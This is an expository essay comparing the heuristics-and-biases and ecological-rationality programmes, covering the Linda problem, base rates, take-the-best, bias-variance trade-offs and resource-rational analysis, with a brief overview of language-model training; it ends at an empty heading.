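# Heuristics and Biases versus Ecological Rationality: Two Ways to Judge AI Departures from Rational Choice

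## The dispute between Kahneman and Gigerenzer

Heuristics-and-biases and ecological rationality are two research programmes in psychology that study how people make judgments and decisions using heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began the heuristics-and-biases programme in the early 1970s. They judged people's reasoning by the rules of logic and probability, and generally described departures from those rules as errors. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer became the programme's best-known critic around 1990. On his view, which he named ecological rationality, a heuristic is rational to the degree that it fits the environment where it is used, and a judgment that breaks a law of logic may be sensible. The dispute now extends to language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, which also choose inconsistently and change their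 answers with the wording of a question.

### The norms

Kahneman and Tversky took their standard from logic, probability theory and expected utility theory. In expected utility theory, an agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Four of these rational-choice norms matter most here:

- Transitivity: someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water.
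- The conjunction rule: rain and wind tomorrow cannot be more probable than rain tomorrow. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A).
- Bayes' rule: a positive test should leave a doctor less sure of a rare disease than of a common one. In symbols, P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) / P(positive).
- Invariance to wording: a patient who accepts an operation with a 90% survival rate also accepts it when the surgeon speaks of a 10% death rate. A change of choice under such rewording is a framing effect.

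A departure is any belief or choice that breaks one of these norms, whether or not it is a mistake. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure that somebody regards as a fault. All four norms concern coherence, the agreement of a person's beliefs or choices with one another. Correspondence is their success measured against the world. A person can have one without the other. For example, a bettor's beliefs about horses can be perfectly coherent and still lead to losing bets.

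### The 1974 programme

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, proposed that people answer hard questions about probability using a few simpler mental operations, called heuristics. They described three: representativeness, availability and anchoring.

Someone who judges by representativeness looks at how closely a thing resembles a class and treats the resemblance as the probability that it belongs there. Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail, so he seems likely to be a librarian, even though farmers far outnumber librarians. To test for this, Tversky and Kahneman had participants read short personality sketches, supposedly a random draw from 100 engineers and lawyers, and judge how probable it was that each described an engineer. Some participants heard that the 100 comprised 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Others heard 30 and 70. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

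posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the sketch is for an engineer than for a lawyer. Everyone read the same sketches, so the likelihood ratio cancels in the comparison, and people who heard "70 engineers" should have given odds (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4 times, as high as people who heard "30 engineers". Both groups gave essentially the same answers. With no sketch at all, they correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3. With a sketch that the experimenters had written to be useless, both groups answered 0.5.

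Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who heard a list of men's and women's names thought it held more names of whichever sex was more famous on that list. Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates that stay close to a starting number. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65.

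Tversky and Kahneman used people's mistakes as evidence of the heuristics behind them. Someone who judges whether a person is an engineer by how closely he resembles one will neglect the base rate, the share of engineers in the group, because resemblance does not depend on it. Neglect of the base rate is therefore evidence that people judge by resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman took vision as their model. People overestimate distances in haze, which reveals that they use blur as a cue to distance. The cue works well on most days, and Tversky and Kahneman likewise called their heuristics "quite useful" in general.

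Kahneman and Tversky also denied that internal consistency was enough for sound judgment. They noted that a gambler who thinks tails becomes more likely after a run of heads can be entirely consistent about it, even though his beliefs conflict with what he knows about coins. They argued that judgments should also fit everything else a person believes. Gigerenzer later emphasized success in the world.

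### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave the most famous demonstration in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda as a 31-year-old woman who was single, outspoken and very bright, and who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

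Tversky and Kahneman expected this error when separate groups judged the two statements, but were surprised that it persisted when people compared the statements side by side. They then tried to remove it with what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations".

| Version of the Linda problem | Respondents | Share favouring "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 students | 85% |
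| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 students | 82% |
| Same scale, "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Choose one statement to bet on, for $10 | 60 students | 56% |
| Nine-point scale, after several statistics courses | 64 graduate students | 36% |

Students who saw "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may have taken the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case they made no mistake. The "whether or not" version rules out that reading. With the new wording, the rate of incoherent answers fell by 25 points, so misreading probably accounts for a fair part of the original result, but more than half of the students still gave the incoherent answer.

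Knowledge of the subject did little to prevent these violations. Practising physicians read about a patient with a blood clot in the lung and ranked "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more probable than "partial paralysis". Across five such cases, the average violation rate was 91%. The experimenters asked 62 physicians how they had interpreted the symptoms, and 60 said they had taken each one to be among those the patient had, not the only one.

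Tversky and Kahneman attributed the result to representativeness. Linda resembles a feminist, so she seems more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A separate group had ranked the statements by how well Linda fitted each, and their average ranking correlated at 0.98 with the average ranking by probability.

### Is it an error at all?

Gigerenzer argued that the norm was too narrow, the wording misled people, and the named heuristics were too vague to test. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) concentrated on the norm. Frequentists, who dominate statistics departments, take probability to be how often something happens in a long series, so for them it does not apply to whether one particular woman works in a bank. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that "probability" has no meaning for a single event, and Gigerenzer remarked that von Mises himself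 would be biased by the psychologists' standard. Subjectivists such as Bruno de Finetti do assign probabilities to single events, but they require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another.

The appeal to de Finetti helps Gigerenzer answer the charge of overconfidence, which is that people who feel 90% sure are right only about 75% of the time. For the Linda problem he needs the frequentist argument instead, because the charge there is that a person's judgments are inconsistent with one another.

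Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism" and thought it far too permissive. They argued that someone who gives a probability of 0.99 both to an event and to its opposite has surely made a mistake, even if the event is unique. The conjunction rule follows from logic and needs no numbers, because A is true whenever "A and B" is true. They added that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that nearly everyone would consider this statement true rather than meaningless.

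In the same issue of the journal, Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that context can undermine even that example. If a patient is on the verge of death, a sensible person might well answer "within a week", taking the question to compare this week with the rest of the year. This is true, but on that reading the two options exclude each other, so the conjunction rule does not apply. The example therefore supports the complaint about wording without weakening the conjunction rule as a norm.

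The complaint about wording is stronger than the one about frequentism. Gigerenzer pointed out that the Oxford English Dictionary lists "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth" among the meanings of "probable", and that "and" in ordinary speech often differs from the logical "and". In the studies he cited, some 10 to 20% of participants seemed to read "bank teller and feminist" as "if she is a bank teller, she is a feminist", and some 20 to 50% took "bank teller" to exclude feminists. He regarded such inferences as intelligent. Working out what a speaker must mean is difficult, and a researcher who checks only for the conjunction rule will mistake skill at it for stupidity. But even at the top of both ranges, these two readings cover only about 70% of participants, while 85% broke the rule, so readings of "probable" would have to explain the rest.

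Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated part of this objection. They granted in 1983 that "feminist bank teller" is the better answer to the question of what Linda might be doing now, because it is more informative. But they did not think informativeness could explain numerical estimates or bets. A bet on "feminist bank teller" pays the same $10 and wins less often, however one interprets "probable", and 56% of students chose it. In their tennis problem, 72% of 93 people thought Björn Borg was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. A different group of 56 saw possible matches written out as sequences of won and lost sets and marked which ones fitted each description. With very few exceptions, they read "and" as a logician would. This is good evidence that people understood the word, but sorting sequences encourages a logical reading, and these were not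 the people who had made the error.

### What happens when people count

Asking for counts avoids any ambiguity in the word "probable". Researchers can ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. According to Gigerenzer's summary of the studies, this wording reduces the share of people who make the conjunction error from about 85% to 20% or less.

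Tversky and Kahneman had already found the effect in 1983, with a different problem. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave the higher figure to the combination. When Tversky and Kahneman first had students estimate the share of men over 55, the rate dropped to 31%. When they asked "how many of the 100 participants" and did not mention percentages, it was 25%, and with both changes together it was 11%. (Their 1996 article puts the 11% down to a reversal of the order of the questions, which does not match the original report.)

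Both sides agree that people reason better when a problem is stated in counts rather than probabilities, but they disagree about why. Gigerenzer argues that questions about frequencies are clear and of a kind that people are good at answering. Kahneman and Tversky argue that counting makes it easy to see that one group is contained in the other, and that people who see this correct their own mistakes.

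These explanations predict different results when people see only one of the two questions, and Kahneman and Tversky tested that case. They described 1,000 women like Linda and asked students how many were bank tellers, how many were feminist bank tellers, or both. Among students who estimated both numbers, 64% respected the conjunction rule. Among those who estimated only one, the median answer was in the range 13 to 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. All the questions asked for frequencies, but the two groups' medians still violated the conjunction rule when students couldn't compare the questions.

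Gigerenzer objected that this violates no one's internal consistency, since no student answered both questions. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was like saying that a drug trial proves nothing because no patient took both the drug and the placebo. The analogy is fair, because people drawn from the same pool are disposed to answer the two questions inconsistently, even if none of them has yet done so. The experiment supports Kahneman and Tversky on the narrow point of why counts help. If the ambiguity of "probable" had been the only problem, asking for counts would have solved it in both designs.

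Kahneman and Tversky's other example is weaker than they made it sound. People's median estimate of the number of seven-letter words ending in "ing" in a few pages of a novel was 13.4, but their median estimate for seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place was only 4.7, although every such "ing" word has an "n" there. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the same people had given both estimates. The 1983 article lists 52 people for one version of the question and 53 for the other, which suggests there were two groups. If so, no individual gave contradictory estimates, and this result too is evidence of a disposition.

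### Base rates

For Bayes' rule the case for frequencies is stronger. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, gives an example in two forms. In probabilities: a disease has a base rate of 0.1, a test detects it with probability 0.9, and the test comes out falsely positive with probability 0.1. How probable is the disease after a positive test? The answer is

(0.1 × 0.9) / [(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1)] = 0.5,

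and most people cannot find it. In what he calls natural frequencies: of 100 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 90 without it, 9 also test positive. Now anyone can see that 9 of the 18 positives are ill. The base rate is already inside the counts, so the multiplications have gone and only a sum and a division remain.

Gigerenzer reports that natural frequencies roughly triple the share of answers that follow Bayes' rule, to about half in his own studies with Ulrich Hoffrage. People can also learn to translate probabilities into frequencies themselves. Of 160 gynaecologists, 21% could work out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram when given probabilities, and 87% could after Gigerenzer and his colleagues taught them to make the translation. A two-hour course raised college students' correct answers from 10% to 90%, where they remained three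 months later. These results are strong evidence against the idea that such errors are as fixed as optical illusions. They are consistent with Tversky and Kahneman's claim in their 1974 article that people rarely discover statistical principles from everyday experience, because the doctors and students learned through instruction.

Gigerenzer also objected that participants in the engineers and lawyers study were told the sketches were drawn at random, when the experimenters had made them up. When he and his colleagues let people draw descriptions from a real urn, he wrote, the neglect of base rates largely disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky checked that study's figures and found that the answers to all six informative sketches still missed the Bayesian value by between 6.6% and 15.5%, in the direction expected if people were judging by resemblance. They also cited an experiment by Mark Gluck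 and Gordon Bower in which people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and got feedback on each one. One disease was three times as common as the other, but afterwards people estimated its frequency among patients with a given symptom as if the two were equally common. Gigerenzer answered with Gluck and Bower's own conclusion, that base rates were "not ignored, only underused". By then the two sides nearly agreed about base rates, since Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1996 that people generally give stated base rates too little weight but do not ignore them, a milder verdict than their 1974 one.

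### Are the heuristics explanations?

Gigerenzer's remaining complaint was that "representativeness" labels judgments without explaining them. A psychologist can say that people who neglect base rates judged by representativeness, and that people who give base rates too much weight anchored on the base rate. Because the theory can fit either result, it doesn't predict which will occur. Gigerenzer compared such explanations to the one given by Molière's doctor, who says that opium makes people sleepy because of its dormitive (sleep-inducing) properties.

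Kahneman and Tversky replied that one can measure representativeness without defining it in advance. One group ranks outcomes by resemblance, another ranks them by probability, and the researcher compares the rankings. That seems right, and a correlation of 0.98 is strong, but it can't be used to predict when people will judge by resemblance rather than by a rule they also know. The 1983 article lists factors that affect this (the wording, the transparency of the problem, the respondent's training) and states that the outcome depends on their balance. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that much good psychology, such as the Gestalt principles of perception, is no more exact.

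Gigerenzer wanted models that specify the steps of a judgment and predict when it will go wrong, and he offered one for confidence. In an experiment he reported in 1991, 80 people answered general-knowledge questions with an average confidence of 67%, but only 52% of their answers were right. When he asked the same people after each block of 50 questions how many they had got right, their estimates also averaged 52%. His model attributed overconfidence to trick questions and predicted that it would vanish with a fair sample of questions. It did vanish in some experiments, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that substantial overconfidence remained in others, which used slightly harder questions, even though the researchers had picked the questions at random. The model was wrong in places, but Gigerenzer claimed it had the virtue of being testable.

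### Scissors and small worlds

These arguments are about individual experiments, but Gigerenzer's larger case is about the kind of world in which people have to make decisions. In *The rationality wars*, a memoir of the dispute, Gigerenzer (2024) traces this case to two earlier writers.

Herbert Simon compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, since studying one blade alone does not explain how the scissors cut. Availability illustrates his point. People who use this heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This works well when the examples they remember are representative, and badly when a few famous names are much easier to recall than the rest. Whether it was reasonable to rely on the heuristic therefore depends on the environment, which a psychologist ignores by looking only at agreement with the laws of probability.

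The other is Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its modern axioms. By Gigerenzer's account, Savage thought the theory binding only in "small worlds", where the agent knows every possible future state and every consequence of every action. Lotteries and roulette are small worlds. A product launch is not, because something may happen that nobody has listed, so there is no complete set of outcomes to assign probabilities to. Other problems are well defined but too big to solve. A traveller who wants the shortest round trip through n towns has (n − 1)!/2 routes to compare, which at 61 towns exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. In large worlds like these no one can calculate the best choice, and Gigerenzer holds that people do better to use simple rules that suit the environment. How well such rules predict is an empirical question, studied in a separate literature.

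Savage's limit weakens the claim that everyone should always maximise expected utility. It weakens the conjunction rule much less, because one can know that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers without a full list of possible futures. Gigerenzer tends to treat these norms as a package, "logical rationality", to be accepted or rejected together, but they do not seem equally vulnerable to this objection.

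### What remains in dispute

The philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop argued in *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002) that much of the dispute is rhetorical, because each side attacks the other's most sweeping statements while their findings conflict far less. The paper's abstract quotes some of the gloomiest of these statements, including Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini's claim that people fall victim to "inevitable illusions" and Stephen Jay Gould's claim that the mind is "not built to work by the rules of probability". Both men were commentators, but Tversky and Kahneman themselves had written in 1983 that their focus on error "neither assumes nor entails that people are perceptually or cognitively inept".

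Gigerenzer's memoir needs care for the same reason. It is lively, and he acknowledges that he took part in the dispute, but he quotes Tversky and Kahneman as concluding in 1974 that people "do not appear to follow the calculus of chance" and omits the next sentence, which says that people's heuristics "sometimes yield reasonable judgments". His own 1991 chapter includes that sentence and correctly dates the passage to 1973. Kahneman and Tversky were no gentler, accusing him of refuting a caricature. He replied that he had never claimed that using frequencies eliminates every bias.

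The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both accept that people use heuristics, that heuristics often work and sometimes fail, that the form of a problem changes how people solve it, and that people avoid many errors when problems use counts instead of percentages. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1996 that the disagreement had "less psychological substance" than it appeared to have.

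Gigerenzer still thinks the philosophers misunderstood the dispute. They took the two camps to disagree about how rational people are, with one stressing the failures and the other the successes, whereas he disputes the standard of rationality itself. He is right that this question remains. More experiments on the Linda problem will not settle whether coherence is a requirement in its own right or only a means to getting things right, which a reasoner may drop when it does not help. Kahneman and Tversky held that the laws of probability remain the correct standard even where nobody follows them. Gigerenzer asks how violating them harms the person who does so, and he reports that a search of the literature found almost no evidence of such harm. He also defends people's responses to framing, on the grounds that a speaker's choice of words carries information and a listener who responds to it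 is inferring what the speaker left unsaid.

### How a language model is trained

Applying these questions to AI requires knowing roughly how a language model produces its answers. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to calculate, from a given text, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. At each position, they compare the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and an algorithm adjusts all the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of these comparisons, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. This training rewards truth and coherence only insofar as they help predict the text, which includes people's errors of judgment as well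 as the textbooks that explain them.

Post-training turns this predictor into something that answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also have people or other models compare pairs of answers, then adjust the network to make the preferred kind more likely. When a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, they reward the model for getting it right. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely with these rewards, to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

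The model produces its answer one token at a time, and the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs.

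## When a simple rule predicts better than a fuller model

Researchers can test Gigerenzer's claim about simple rules in large worlds by running such a rule and a standard statistical method on the same real data and counting how often each gives the right answer. In several of these tests, the simple rule was right more often, even though the scoring did not penalize extra calculation. These results are the strongest technical argument for ecological rationality. The tests measure correspondence because they score rules by accuracy, and ordinary statistics can explain why ignoring information sometimes makes a rule more accurate.

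### Take-the-best

The best-known of these rules is take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed it as a model of how people answer questions from memory, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who does not know the populations can fall back on cues, which here are yes-or-no facts associated with size. A cue's validity is how often it is right when it favours one city over the other:

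validity = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers).

When only one of two cities has a football team in the top league, that city is the larger one 87% of the time, so having a team is a cue with a validity of 0.87.

A person who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one. A person who has heard of both follows three rules:

1. Search rule: go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
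2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which one city has a "yes" and the other does not.
3. Decision rule: choose the city with the "yes".

If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses. Here are the nine cues for two pairs of cities:

| Cue | Validity | Bremen | Duisburg | Essen | Dortmund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | no | no | yes | yes |
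| Top-league football team | 0.87 | yes | no | no | yes |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no | no | no |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | no | no | yes | no |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | no | no | no | no |

The top two cues can't separate Bremen from Duisburg, because both cities have a "no" on each. The next cue is whether a city has a top-league team. Bremen has one and Duisburg does not, so the search stops and the answer is Bremen. This is correct, since Bremen had 551,219 inhabitants and Duisburg had 535,447. Someone using take-the-best never reaches the industrial-belt cue, which favors Duisburg.

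The football cue also decides between Essen and Dortmund, this time wrongly. It picks Dortmund, which has the team, although Essen has about 28,000 more people. Essen's one-letter licence plate is also a clue to its size, but take-the-best ignores it because later cues cannot change a choice made on an earlier one, however many favour Essen.

### The contests

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew anywhere from none to all of the facts about those they recognised. They compared take-the-best mainly with multiple regression, which adds up the cues after weighting them to fit the known populations as closely as possible. Averaged over all states of knowledge, take-the-best got 65.8% of the pairs right and regression 65.7%.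 Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, out of a possible 20.

That is a draw, though regression was slightly ahead, by 69.4% to 69.1%, among simulated people who knew every fact about the cities they recognised. A draw was still remarkable. Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked experienced decision theorists to guess the results of such contests, and they consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse. But the 1996 contest did not test prediction, because Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the cue validities from the same 83 cities they used for scoring, and they gave regression the actual populations.

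The simulation also produced a less-is-more effect, in which people with less knowledge do better. Imagine someone who knows nothing about German cities except which names sound familiar. If she recognises half of them, then in about half of all pairs she recognises exactly one city. Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed, from a survey of 26 Chicago students, that the recognised city is the larger one 80% of the time. She guesses on the other pairs, so she scores

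0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Someone who recognises every city but knows nothing else about them can only guess, and scores 0.5. Because people hear about large cities more often than small ones, a person who recognises only some of the cities can use recognition as a clue to size and do better. This effect depends on recognition staying 80% accurate as people learn more names, which the simulation assumed. American students did slightly better on German cities than on American ones, which is some evidence for the effect in real people.

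A proper test of prediction scores each method on data held back from fitting. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran such a test in 1999 on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the average scores, which include two further methods, tallying and Minimalist. Tallying counts the cues for and against each option and ignores their weights. Minimalist is take-the-best with the cues in random order.

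| Method | Cues used, of 7.7 on average | Correct on the fitting data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the original sample best, but its accuracy fell by nine points on new data, compared with four for take-the-best. Regression had overfitted, meaning that its weights partly reflected chance patterns in the sample that did not recur.

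*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) compared take-the-best with machine-learning methods on the German cities, varying how many cities each method could learn from. The rivals included a simple neural network, a method that copies the answer from the most similar known case, and two programs that build decision trees. Nick Chater and colleagues had run a similar comparison in 2003 and found that take-the-best was competitive only when it learned from 40% of the cities or fewer. But they had scored the methods on all the cities, including those used for training, which favours a method that memorises. When Brighton scored them only on unseen cities, take-the-best was the most accurate at every sample size. This is a good result for such a simple rule, though even the largest sample contained fewer than 83 cities.

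### Why ignoring information can help

The explanation comes from a standard result in statistics. Suppose someone fits a method to many different samples from the same environment and writes down its prediction for one particular case each time. The statistical bias is the gap between the average of these predictions and the true value. The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own average, here across training samples. (Researchers can also measure variance across repeated runs of one trained model, which is a different quantity.) Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. Then

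expected squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance + noise.

To see why, split each miss into two parts:

prediction − truth = (average prediction − truth) + (prediction − average prediction).

Squaring this and averaging over samples gives the squared bias, the variance and a cross term. The cross term is zero because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. Noise adds its own variance to the total.

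When Gigerenzer and Brighton write that a biased mind can make better inferences, they mean statistical bias, which has nothing to do with irrationality, although they plainly intend the pun on cognitive bias.

In a made-up example, a simple rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, for a total error of 5. This leaves out noise, which is the same for every method. A fuller model has a squared bias of only 1, because it can fit the true pattern more closely, but a variance of 6, because it also fits the chance variation in each sample. Its total error is 7, so the simple rule predicts better.

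Variance usually shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data, while the bias of a rigid method stays the same. With ten times as much data, the simple rule's error falls to 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 and the fuller model's to 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. With k times the original data, the errors are 4 + 1/k and 1 + 6/k. These are equal when k is 5/3, so in this example the simple rule loses its advantage once there is two-thirds more data.

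Gigerenzer and Brighton use temperature data to show that a simpler model can predict better than a more complex one. They took samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000 and fitted curves ranging from straight lines to high-degree polynomials. The more complex curves always fit the sample better, but a polynomial of degree 4 best predicted temperatures outside it. They also ran an artificial version in which the true curve was a cubic. With 30 noisy observations, a quadratic predicted better than a polynomial of degree 10, even though only the latter can match a cubic.

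They then asked whether variance also explains the success of take-the-best. In two artificial environments, they compared it with a more thorough version that recalculates the validity of the remaining cues each time it picks one, to allow for what the earlier cues have already settled. Take-the-best predicted better in the first environment, where the cues were nested, so that anything with a "yes" on a demanding cue also had a "yes" on all the easier ones. The thorough version predicted better in the second, where the cues were unrelated and each was much less important than the one before. In both environments, variance accounted for almost all of the difference.

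Take-the-best had no statistical bias in either environment, but it had the lower variance in one and the higher variance in the other. The simple rule in the made-up example, by contrast, has less variance but more bias. The experiment therefore supports Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim about variance better than it supports their slogan about biased minds.

### Where simple rules do well

Scarce data is the condition that matters most, since variance is largest when samples are small. Noisy data has a similar effect.

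Correlated cues also help simple rules. If cities with universities also tend to have train stations, regression must estimate each cue's separate contribution, and in a small sample those estimates depend heavily on which cities are included. Take-the-best avoids this estimation. It also loses little by stopping early, because the cues it skips mostly repeat the information in the cue it used.

A dominant cue works differently, by making take-the-best as good as a weighted sum but no better. Suppose the true weights of four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight exceeds the sum of all those after it, so the later cues can never reverse a choice based on an earlier one, and take-the-best gives the same answers as a linear model with those weights. Take-the-best still lost in Gigerenzer and Brighton's steep environment, because an unbiased rule can have too much variance.

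The last condition that favors a simple rule is an unstable environment. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that the most important relationships tend to last when the environment changes, while minor ones appear and disappear. For example, April will probably be rainy in northern places again next year, but the number of flowers in May also depends on temperature, seeds and insects. A rule that relies only on the main cue is therefore less likely to depend on a relationship that no longer holds. The argument is plausible, but it fails if the main cue itself changes.

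Some evidence comes from investment, a noisy and unstable setting. Harry Markowitz won the Nobel prize in economics for a method of calculating the best mix of assets, but he divided his own retirement money equally among the options. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal that compared this equal split with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. The optimising methods used ten years of past returns, but none consistently earned more than the equal split, which came first on one measure of performance, second on another and fifth on a third.

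All of this supports one kind of departure from rational choice, which is leaving available information unused. It does not show that incoherence makes people more accurate. Take-the-best ranks cities much as a dictionary orders words, by the first difference between them, so its choices are transitive except when it has to guess between cities with identical cue values. Minimalist can produce a preference cycle because it may use a different cue for each pair, and it was the least accurate of the four methods on new data. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that a rule that can be intransitive need not be so often, or lose much accuracy as a result. In their city contest, Minimalist was only about one percentage point behind the leaders. Incoherence therefore did little harm to accuracy in this case, but nothing suggests that it was the source of that accuracy.

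### The Bayesian reply

The main reply is that simple rules succeed because of what they assume about the world, and that a method with milder assumptions would do even better. Parpart, Jones and Love argue this in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), using a proof and a new set of comparisons between methods.

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for how the world might be before seeing the data, and updates it using Bayes' rule. A strong prior needs a lot of evidence to shift it. In regression, one can express a prior belief that the cues have modest weights by choosing the weights w that minimise

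(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights).

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the penalty pulls all the weights towards zero. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the learner already knows which way each cue points, and prove that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights become equal relative to one another. Only relative weights matter when choosing between two options, so the learner simply counts cues, which is tallying. With a prior that instead suppresses the correlations between cues, the limit is take-the-best. Data cannot override an infinitely strong prior, so both rules ignore the same features of the data however much there is.

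This places the simple rules at one end of a scale and ordinary regression at the other, with other methods in between. Parpart and colleagues tested methods across the scale on the same 20 data sets, learning from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. They found less-is-more effects, with take-the-best beating ordinary regression on 18 of the 20 data sets when learning from 10 or 20 comparisons. But methods in the middle of the scale beat tallying on all 20 and usually beat take-the-best. For house prices, take-the-best was ahead of ordinary regression after 20 comparisons and behind it after 100, as the variance argument predicts.

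Ordinary regression, which has no prior, was therefore easy to beat. The original contests made it even easier to beat by recording measurements such as floor space only as above the median or not, which removed detail that regression could have used. Gigerenzer and Brighton knew about intermediate methods. They mention penalised regression as another case where adding statistical bias improves predictions, but they take it as support for their view.

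Parpart and colleagues go further and write that more information "is always better". That holds if, as they specify, the prior matches the environment, but in Savage's large worlds nobody can be sure that it does. They also found the best strength of prior by comparing scores on the test cases, and it varied from one data set to another. A person with ten observations would have to guess the strength or use some of the ten to estimate it. Take-the-best has no such parameter to set. The reply is therefore convincing about why simple rules work, but less so about what a person with little data and no idea of the right prior ought to do.

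If take-the-best works because it resembles Bayesian inference with a suitable prior, then its success is not evidence against probability theory as a standard of rationality. Gigerenzer can still say that a person who follows the rule is reasoning well. But he can't conclude that probability theory is the wrong standard just because the rule predicts better while ignoring information that probability theory would use.

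### Counting the cost of thinking

So far computation has been free. For a real mind it costs time and effort, and this gives a separate reason to use simple rules. Resource-rational analysis is a research programme that builds this cost into the standard of rationality itself. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using the cognitive strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources, and he took the underlying idea, bounded optimality, from artificial intelligence. In symbols, the best strategy is the one that maximises

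expected benefit of the resulting decisions − cost of the computation.

Averaged over the 20 data sets, regression was right 77% of the time on the fitting data using 7.7 cues, and take-the-best was right 75% of the time using 2.4. If a right answer is worth 1 and we subtract c for each cue looked up, regression is worth 0.77 − 7.7c and take-the-best 0.75 − 2.4c. Take-the-best is then the better choice, despite being less accurate, when c exceeds about 0.004, or 0.4% of the value of a right answer.

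In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue that models of this kind can reconcile people's most impressive mental abilities with their apparent irrationality. The same person can be very good at vision and language and still misjudge a probability, if a more careful judgment would have taken more time and effort than it was worth. Lieder and Griffiths take a middle position in the dispute. They keep the idea of an optimum, as Kahneman and Tversky did, but they don't count a departure from logic or probability as an error when avoiding it would take too much time or effort.

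Gigerenzer and Brighton object that a trade-off between accuracy and effort cannot fully explain why people use heuristics, because in less-is-more cases the simple rule is more accurate and also takes less effort. Todd and Gigerenzer add that working out the best moment to stop thinking may take more thought than the original problem. This second objection is serious if people must do that calculation each time, but less so if evolution or long practice has already produced a good strategy. Take-the-best needs similar preparation. Ranking the nine city cues from scratch would mean checking each of them against 3,403 pairs, or 30,627 comparisons in all, so the rule may be hard to learn even though it is easy to use. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a computational model of how people discover heuristics.

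A larger worry about resource-rational analysis is that researchers seldom directly measure how many resources a thought uses. If they can choose that amount after seeing the behaviour, they can make almost any shortcut look optimal. Gigerenzer's complaint that representativeness could explain any result would then apply here too.

### What carries over to large networks

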